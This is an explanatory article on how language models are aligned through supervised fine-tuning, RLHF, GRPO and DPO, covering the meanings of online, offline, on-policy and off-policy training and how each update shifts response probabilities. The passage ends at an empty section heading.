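# Online and offline preference alignment for generative models: on-policy, off-policy and demonstration-based training

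## How generative models are trained on demonstrations and preferences

A generative model produces new text, images or other data after training on many examples. Large language models, the kind behind chat assistants, start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the internet. A model that predicts text well is not necessarily a good assistant. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages do that. Preference alignment is further training that turns a pretrained model into one people want to use, based on written examples of good answers and judgments about which of several answers is better.

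The main methods are recent. Christiano and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summarisation in 2020. In 2021 several groups showed that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers, improves how it handles new tasks when the training examples come with instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined SFT and RLHF to build InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without reinforcement learning, followed in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that it took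 people until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work.

### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of one. For a prompt $x$ it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

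$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2})\;\cdots\;\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For text, the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, and the action is the next token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for step-by-step decisions. The next state is the old text plus the new token, and the reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, when the finished response is scored. A 500-token answer therefore gets a single score, which doesn't show how much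 each token contributed to it.

Appending a token is deterministic, so one can also treat the entire response as a single action. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this coarser formulation, which keeps the formulas short.

### Imitation: the SFT loss

Supervised fine-tuning needs a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with demonstrations, which are responses by a human or a stronger model for the learner to imitate. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of those responses:

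$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A demonstration token to which the model assigns probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigns 0.01 adds 4.6. Each update changes the weights to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes each token as having the same coefficient in the update, 1, with no score to make one demonstration count more than another.

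Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts for 16 passes over the data. The model was already overfitting after the first pass, as measured by the loss on held-out examples, but further passes still improved human ratings. So even at this stage, the SFT loss was an imperfect guide to what people liked.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

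Judging answers is often easier than writing them. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one, written $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. To turn such labels into something a model can optimise, most work assumes that each response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that the scores determine how often people prefer one response to another. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

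$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula also cannot represent cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Song and colleagues explicitly adopt this restriction as a simplification.

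A reward model is a network that learns to estimate these scores. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of token probabilities. Training fits its score $r_\phi$ (with $\phi$ for its own weights) by making the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

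For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt across 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers inside it. The score that the next training stage maximises is therefore quite noisy.

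### The objective of RLHF

The last stage of RLHF looks for a policy whose responses score highly without straying far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the current model produces. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because without the penalty the current model can collapse onto a few high-scoring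 answers.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. With the trained policy first, as in the objective above, the usual name is reverse KL; with the reference first, forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

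Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B.

| Reference policy (A, B) | Trained policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the first row, training has nearly eliminated a response that the reference policy often gave. Reverse KL stays small and would reach only 0.69 if B vanished completely, whereas forward KL would become infinite. In the second row, training has made a rare response common, and reverse KL is larger than forward KL. A reverse KL penalty therefore penalises dropping old behaviour much less than taking up behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL with the demonstrators' distribution in place of the reference policy.

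Reverse and forward KL also differ in the data they require. Reverse KL is an average over responses from $\pi_\theta$, so, as Song and colleagues stress, estimating it requires samples from the model being trained, which keeps changing. Forward KL needs only samples from the reference policy, which is fixed, so one batch can be used throughout training.

### PPO and GRPO

RLHF cannot compute the average reward over all possible responses or backpropagate gradients through the sampling of discrete tokens, so it estimates the gradient from sampled responses. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the update raises the probability of tokens in responses that scored higher than expected and lowers it for tokens in the rest. The difference between a response's score and the expected score is called the advantage.

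*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in early RLHF. PPO alternates between collecting samples and updating the model over several passes through them, with a clipping rule to discourage large changes in token probabilities. To estimate the advantage, it trains a second network, the value function, which predicts the reward to come from any partial response. InstructGPT subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. Its PPO stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, so training on comparisons improved the model beyond what demonstrations had achieved.

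Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in February 2024, removes the value function. The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts at a maths problem earns 1 and the others 0, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question and put the KL penalty directly into the loss. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the value function reduces the number of large networks held in memory from PPO's three to two, the current and reference policies. But a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal because all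 its advantages are zero, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

### DPO: the same objective without sampling

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and noticed that its solution has an exact formula. Take one prompt and a general reward $r$. Write $m(y)$ for $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the reference probability weighted according to the reward. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

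$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{m(y)}\right]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It does not sum to 1, so divide it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, at the cost of an extra term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

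$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference policy assigns 50% each to responses A and B, with rewards 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives A 73% when $\beta = 1$, 52% when $\beta = 10$, and nearly 100% when $\beta = 0.1$.

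Direct use of the formula fails because $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are around $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. But the equation also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same in both. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B. Neither equals the true reward, but their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

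What remains is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score. With $\rho_\theta(y)$ short for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

The quantity $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ is called the implicit reward. Training needs four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the trained policy and under the reference policy, and never generates text. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF, which later researchers have disputed. Their recipe for DPO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses in each pair. When a public dataset's source model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses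 and use it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that generated the data.

DPO has a weakness when the labels are unanimous. If A beats B every time, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite gap in reward, so the loss keeps pushing B's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$. A pair with a single label always looks unanimous, even if one person in five would have chosen the other response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the open-ended push with a squared error around a fixed target:

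$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left(\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

If the reference policy is even and A wins every comparison, IPO converges to a 62% probability for A when $\beta = 1$ and 51% when $\beta = 10$, while DPO approaches 100% in both cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference on toy problems with three or four actions and left language models to future work.

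## Offline, online, on-policy and off-policy: what the words mean

"Offline" and "off-policy" mean different things, as do "online" and "on-policy", but many researchers treat each pair as near synonyms. Researchers usually call DPO offline and PPO online, and many also call DPO off-policy and PPO on-policy. The definitions of all four terms also vary across papers on language models.

Both pairs of terms come from reinforcement learning. An online learner keeps acting and learns from what happens, while an offline learner has only a fixed record of past actions. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe whose actions are in the data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes the target policy, which training improves, from the behavior policy, which chooses the actions. An on-policy method uses the same policy for both, while an off-policy method can learn from a different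 behavior policy, such as a human demonstrator's.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning with a classic exercise in which an agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes takes a random step to explore. Q-learning, which is off-policy, learns the shortest path, right along the edge, because it evaluates a policy that never takes random steps. SARSA, which is on-policy, learns a longer path away from the edge because it evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, including the random steps. Both agents learn online, so online learning can be off-policy. *BPO* (2024) likewise describes on-policy training of language models as a special case of online training, which also includes training on samples from intermediate versions of the model.

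### Four separate questions

A language model's response and the judgment of it often come from different sources at different times, so there is more to keep apart than in the cliff exercise. Four questions do most of the work:

- When did the responses come into being: before training, or while it was running?
- Who produced them: a person, another model, an earlier version of the learner, or the learner as it is now?
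- What label do they carry: "imitate this", "this beats that", a score, or a teacher's probabilities for each token?
- Does the label contain new human judgment, or does it come from a program, a model or an existing dataset?

The terms are clearest when offline and online describe when the data is collected, and on-policy and off-policy describe where the responses come from. Neither pair describes the form of the label. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that the choice of algorithm doesn't determine where the data comes from. DPO becomes an online method once there is a way to compare fresh responses. Similarly, a teacher's token probabilities can accompany text written by either the teacher or the learner, and in on-policy distillation the learner writes the text.

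The question about human judgment is the easiest to overlook because a person's comparison from last year, a reward model's score, a passed software test and another model's verdict can all drive the same kind of update. Only new human comparisons add previously unrecorded information about what people want.

### Definitions in use

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, classify training by where the trajectory comes from, which for ordinary text means the response. Training is on-policy if the current model generated the response, and off-policy if the response came from a person, a teacher, a preference dataset or an earlier version of the learner. They distinguish this from offline and online, which in reinforcement learning describe whether the dataset is fixed.

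Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, divide data by when it was collected and whether training reuses it. Offline demonstrations exist before training starts, whoever wrote them. A response that the model generates in round 5 is on-policy in round 5 and off-policy if training uses it again in round 6. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues also sample 24 responses per prompt from the starting model before training. These responses don't clearly fit one category, because they predate training like the demonstrations but come from the model like its old outputs. They appear in both the "offline" and the "off-policy" variants of the method.

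A third definition ignores both date and author. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, call a response on-policy if the reference policy gives it more than some small probability:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$$

They took this usage from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), who acknowledge in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that the word has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, but justify their usage by arguing that fine-tuning does not change a model's sampling probabilities much.

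Yang, Luo and colleagues also provide a case that the three definitions classify differently. They work with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and often describes things that aren't there. LLaVA generates an answer, and GPT-4V, a stronger model, corrects the false sentences with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tune LLaVA on the corrected answers and the dataset's reference answers, and use the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference policy for DPO.

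A corrected answer is off-policy by Zhao and colleagues' definition, because an external model supplied part of it. Cheng and colleagues would call it offline data, because it existed before preference training. By the threshold definition, it can start off-policy and become on-policy once fine-tuning has made it probable enough, which is why Yang, Luo and colleagues call the fine-tuning step "on-policy alignment". The step clearly improved DPO in their comparison on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, so the threshold captures something that matters for training. But Rafailov and colleagues recommended much the same step for DPO when the source of a dataset is unavailable, and they did not claim that it turned other models' responses into the learner's own.

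The threshold also has a technical problem. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of 50% has a total probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. A bizarre five-token response in which each token has a probability of one in a thousand has a far higher total probability, $10^{-15}$. Any $\epsilon$ low enough to include the ordinary long response therefore also includes the bizarre short one. A threshold on the average probability per token would make more sense.

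Zhang and colleagues don't keep to their own threshold when they later call their preference pairs on-policy "by definition" because the model generated them. For one type of pair, the model generates the preferred answer from a special prompt and an image with an added close-up of the relevant region, and the rejected answer from an image with that region partly erased. DPO then treats both as answers to the original image and prompt, under which the model might have been unlikely to produce either. The researchers do discard pairs with high perplexity, a per-token measure of how improbable a text is. This filter comes closer to testing their definition than checking whether the model generated the answers.

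### Hard cases

The table lists the answers to the four questions for eight common arrangements. It uses "on-policy" in the strict sense, meaning that the responses come from the model as it is at the time of the update.

| Case | When, and from whom | Label | New human judgment during training? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs from the starting checkpoint | Before training, from the starting model | Comparison | No | Offline; off-policy after the first update |
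| PPO against a reward model fitted once to old human labels | During training, from the current model | Score | No | Online; on-policy when each batch is new |
| Several updates on one batch | During training, from the model a few updates ago | Usually a score | Usually no | Online; on-policy for the first update only |
| Replayed samples | Earlier in training, from older versions | Usually a stored score | No | Off-policy; online if new samples keep arriving |
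| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Before a round of training, from the model at that point | Imitate | Only if people do the filtering | Offline if done once; off-policy after the first update |
| DPO on fresh pairs with another model's labels | During training, from the current model | Comparison | No | Online, on-policy |
| New human labels every few weeks | Between rounds, from a recent version | Comparison | Yes | Offline within a round, online across rounds; mostly off-policy |
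| Agent in a live software environment | During training, from the current model, with replies from the software | Often a score for completing the task | Usually no | Online; on-policy if training uses the attempt at once |

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two mismatches between the dataset and the learner. One exists from the start if another model wrote the dataset, and the other builds up as training changes the learner. Sampling pairs from the starting checkpoint removes only the first mismatch, so those pairs become off-policy during training. Under the probability threshold, however, a pair that passes once remains on-policy for the whole run, because the threshold depends on the reference policy, which never changes.

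PPO normally makes several updates on one batch, so the strict meaning would make much of PPO off-policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues still count PPO and GRPO as on-policy. Both algorithms weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it. If a token's probability has risen from 20% to 24%, its weight is 1.2. In their view, this weighting corrects a minor shift within one iteration, which is different from learning from another policy altogether. This convention seems reasonable, but the boundary is a matter of degree, and the number of updates since generation is more informative than the label "on-policy" or "off-policy".

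Training can be both online and off-policy. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes a system that generates new responses while it trains on earlier ones, so that neither process has to wait for the other. Training can also be both offline and on-policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by saving every batch from an online run and then running the offline version of the algorithm on those batches in their original order. With the same starting weights, the second run repeated the first, apart from numerical noise from the hardware. Each batch therefore matched the model being trained on it, although the whole dataset existed in advance. Shuffling the batches removes this match, even though the responses are the same. Nobody would train this way in practice,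 since it requires the online run first.

Filtered self-training applies the loss used for demonstrations to the model's own responses. In the version that Gao and colleagues describe, the model answers a set of questions and is then trained with ordinary SFT on only the correct answers. The wrong answers have a coefficient of zero in the update, so nothing pushes down their probability.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses the term "batched on-policy" for data that arrives in rounds, a middle category between a fixed dataset and fresh samples at every update. Working in rounds suits developers who send responses to human labelers at intervals. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, also work in rounds, but with a trained classifier instead of people. Their model generates several answers to each question about an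 image, and the classifier, which also sees the correct answer, estimates the chance that each one contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest estimate becomes the winner and the one with the highest becomes the loser. They drop questions whose answers all pass or all fail. They call this data on-policy, though within each round the model moves away from the version that generated it. Experiments on semi-online training have measured how much the interval between refreshes matters.

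Software agents come closest to the original meaning of online. Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent also receives output it did not write, such as an error message or a changed web page. Its training data may still mix on-policy and off-policy samples. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces. ARPO stores successful attempts and adds one to a GRPO group when every new attempt has failed. This restores a learning signal by making the group's rewards unequal, but the added attempt is off-policy.

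### Fresh responses, old judgment

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an online agent learns new facts about what earns reward. When it tries an unfamiliar move in a video game, it finds out what the move is worth. Tang and colleagues point out that online RLHF usually lacks this advantage, because the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that an offline method would use directly. The reward model can score new responses, but only by extrapolating from old human choices, and it has to extrapolate further as the policy moves away from the responses in those pairs.

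Researchers disagree about whether RLHF with a fixed reward model is online. Guo and colleagues call it online because the reward model can score responses throughout training. *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization* (2024) defines offline training as involving no further use of reward models and no new human labels, so RLHF is not offline under its definition either. But Gao and colleagues report that there is no agreed definition for language models, and that some researchers class this form of RLHF as offline.

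One remedy is to have people judge the fresh responses, but this is expensive. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in behaviour after about 2,000 training steps, which took about 256,000 samples. They therefore replaced the human with a language model and called the method online AI feedback. At each step, the current model generates two responses to a prompt. A second model, the annotator, follows instructions describing a good response to choose the better one. It judges the pair in both orders, and averaging the results cancels any bias towards the first or second position. The current model then takes an ordinary DPO step on the pair. The method also works with IPO and other losses for preference pairs, and it needs no separate reward model.

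The learner was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of the Google models in the study, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. In summarising Reddit posts, human raters preferred online DPO 64% of the time and offline DPO 8% of the time, and the rest were ties. Offline DPO improved until about step 3,500 and then got sharply worse, while online DPO kept improving.

It is tempting to credit the fresh responses for all of this, but the comparison changed the label as well. Offline DPO trained on human choices, and online DPO on the choices of a large model. When Guo and colleagues varied the annotator and had another model, Gemini Pro, judge the results, the advantage depended heavily on the annotator's size:

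| Annotator for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% |

With the two smaller annotators, training on fresh responses did not beat training on old responses with human labels. Human raters saw less of a difference with the smallest annotator, scoring that version 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. In another test, the researchers kept the fresh responses but took the labels from a fixed reward model. The resulting model won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO with the PaLM 2-L annotator.

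With an AI annotator, people can still add new judgment in a limited way, by changing its instructions. When Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to favour helpful and very short answers, the average length on a helpfulness task fell from about 120 tokens to 40, without any new human comparisons. The quality score also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26, only slightly above the SFT model's 3.19.

A more recent use of "online" emphasizes the judge. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), it refers to written feedback from an expert, which the method tries to use sparingly. All the experiments use GRPO, so even the baseline, in which a weaker model grades alone, trains on fresh responses. In the experiments on planning alignment research, the expert was a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

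## How the source of the data changes the update

SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO all work by changing the log-probabilities of particular responses. They differ in which responses these are and how hard each one is pushed up or down. For a single prompt, they change the weights in these directions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{SFT:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\\
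\text{Policy gradient:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\\
\text{DPO:}\quad & \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w_\theta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method and the basis for PPO and GRPO. Its baseline $b$ is usually the average reward. The line omits the KL penalty, whose gradient is zero while the trained policy equals the reference policy. In the third line, the weight is $w_\theta=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)\big)$, where $\rho_\theta$ is again the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's.

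SFT raises the log-probability of every demonstrated response with the same coefficient. The policy gradient raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage, $r(x,y)-b$, but each response contributes only as often as the model samples it. DPO raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal coefficients, which start at $\beta/2$ and shrink as the model learns to favor the preferred response.

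The first two lines are more alike than they look, because much of the difference between imitation and reinforcement comes from who wrote the responses. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when the demonstrations are the model's own answers, filtered to keep the correct ones, the SFT gradient equals, up to a positive factor, the REINFORCE gradient with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. Answers from another source add terms weighted by the source's probability of writing them divided by the model's.

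### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, each with its own logit, the raw score that softmax turns into a probability. The derivative of $\log\pi(y)$ is $1-\pi(y)$ with respect to the logit of $y$ and $-\pi(y')$ with respect to the logit of any other response $y'$. The table shows how each method would change the logits, before multiplying by the learning rate.

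| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected policy gradient | −0.091 | +0.089 | +0.002 |
| SFT on C | −0.90 | −0.099 | +0.999 |
| DPO on "C beats A" | −β/2 | 0 | +β/2 |

The average reward is 0.101, and each policy-gradient entry is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and that average. C is the best response by a wide margin, but the model produces it only once in a thousand attempts, so its logit barely moves, and most of the increase goes to B's logit.

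SFT pushes C's logit up about 500 times as hard. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as both the strength and the weakness of the method, because the largest corrections go to the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Such a token may teach the model something new, or it may be an error or an arbitrary choice of words, and the loss does not distinguish between these cases.

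*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) makes a stronger claim about this weakness. It rewrites SFT as a policy gradient that rewards only an exact match with the demonstration and multiplies the update by a weight of one over the response's probability, or 1,000 for C. It attributes SFT's poor generalisation to this weight, which grows without limit as the probability falls. But in this formula the model would draw C only once in a thousand attempts, so the weight and the probability cancel, and the push on C's logit stays below 1 however unlikely C is.

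DPO starts from the reference policy here, so $w_\theta$ is 0.5. The updates for C and A both contain the current probabilities, which cancel in the subtraction. B's logit therefore stays the same, but its probability still changes. Once training has raised C's logit by 1 and lowered A's by 1, A has 76.5%, B has 22.9% and C has 0.6%. B has gained 13 percentage points from a comparison that did not involve it, while C has gained half a point. If training continues, B peaks at 62% before C overtakes it. B is a decent response, but DPO never used its reward, so a bad response in its place would have gained just as much.

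SFT on C also raises B's probability for a while, because B's logit falls more slowly than A's. B's probability peaks at just under a third, then falls as C's approaches 1. SFT lowers the logit of every response except the demonstrated one, whereas this DPO update doesn't change the logits of unlabelled responses. Real models share weights between responses, so even a DPO update can change the logits of unlabelled ones.

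### What sampling cannot reach

The expected gradient averages over on-policy updates that mostly teach the model nothing about C but occasionally teach it a lot. If the model draws 64 responses, the chance that C appears at all is about 6%, and it takes about 690 draws to have an even chance of seeing it. In a group without C, the advantages sum to zero, so the update leaves C's logit unchanged. In a group with 57 copies of A, 6 of B and 1 of C, C's advantage under GRPO is 5, compared with 2.3 for B and −0.3 for A.

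On-policy training can therefore strengthen only responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. Demonstrations can also teach responses it never produces, such as C, because someone else has already found them. On-policy updates stay closer to the model's existing behavior, which may also help it keep its old abilities. Research on forgetting has examined this directly.

The limit is easy to see when a program marks answers right or wrong. In the maths experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO needed at least one correct and one incorrect sample to form a pair, so training skipped any problem that lacked either. It skipped roughly half of the problems in each batch, some because they were too easy and others because they were too hard. Repeating a hard problem would not help until the model happened to solve it.

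### When the preferred response loses probability too

In the three-response example, DPO always makes C more likely, but in real models the preferred response often becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses during training even as the preference loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the winner's log-probability drops from −100 to −110 and the loser's from −100 to −130, the margin grows by 20 and the loss falls. The probability lost by both must go to other responses.

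Razin and colleagues produced the effect with the smallest possible dataset, one prompt with two one-word answers. They took statements that a model must agree or disagree with, briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred words, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". They call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to an answer with the opposite meaning, and benign when it moves to one with a similar meaning.

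Their explanation starts with how a language model computes each token's logit, which is the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Suppose "No" has the vector (−1, 0.1), "Never" has (−1, −0.3) and "Yes" has (1, 1), with the first coordinate separating negative words from affirmative ones. If DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" and the update changes only the context vector, that vector moves along the difference between the two words, (0, 0.4), in which their shared negative meaning cancels out. The logits then change in proportion to 0.04 for "No", −0.12 for "Never" and 0.4 for "Yes". With starting probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" becomes less likely even though its logit rises, because the logit for "Yes" rises more.

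For longer responses, the theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are similar. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity with a score for each pair, called CHES, and trained on groups of 512 pairs with low to high scores. On UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, the group with the higher CHES score showed more severe displacement in every case. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording differs, did not predict displacement.

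In one experiment, DPO training meant to make models refuse harmful requests more often made them refuse less often. Just before training, each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals instead. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. On a different set of pairs, written by various other models and labelled by people, the preferred responses became more likely and refusals did not drop. Having the model write its own pairs therefore does not prevent such a drop if the two responses are nearly the same.

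### Pushing down what is already unlikely

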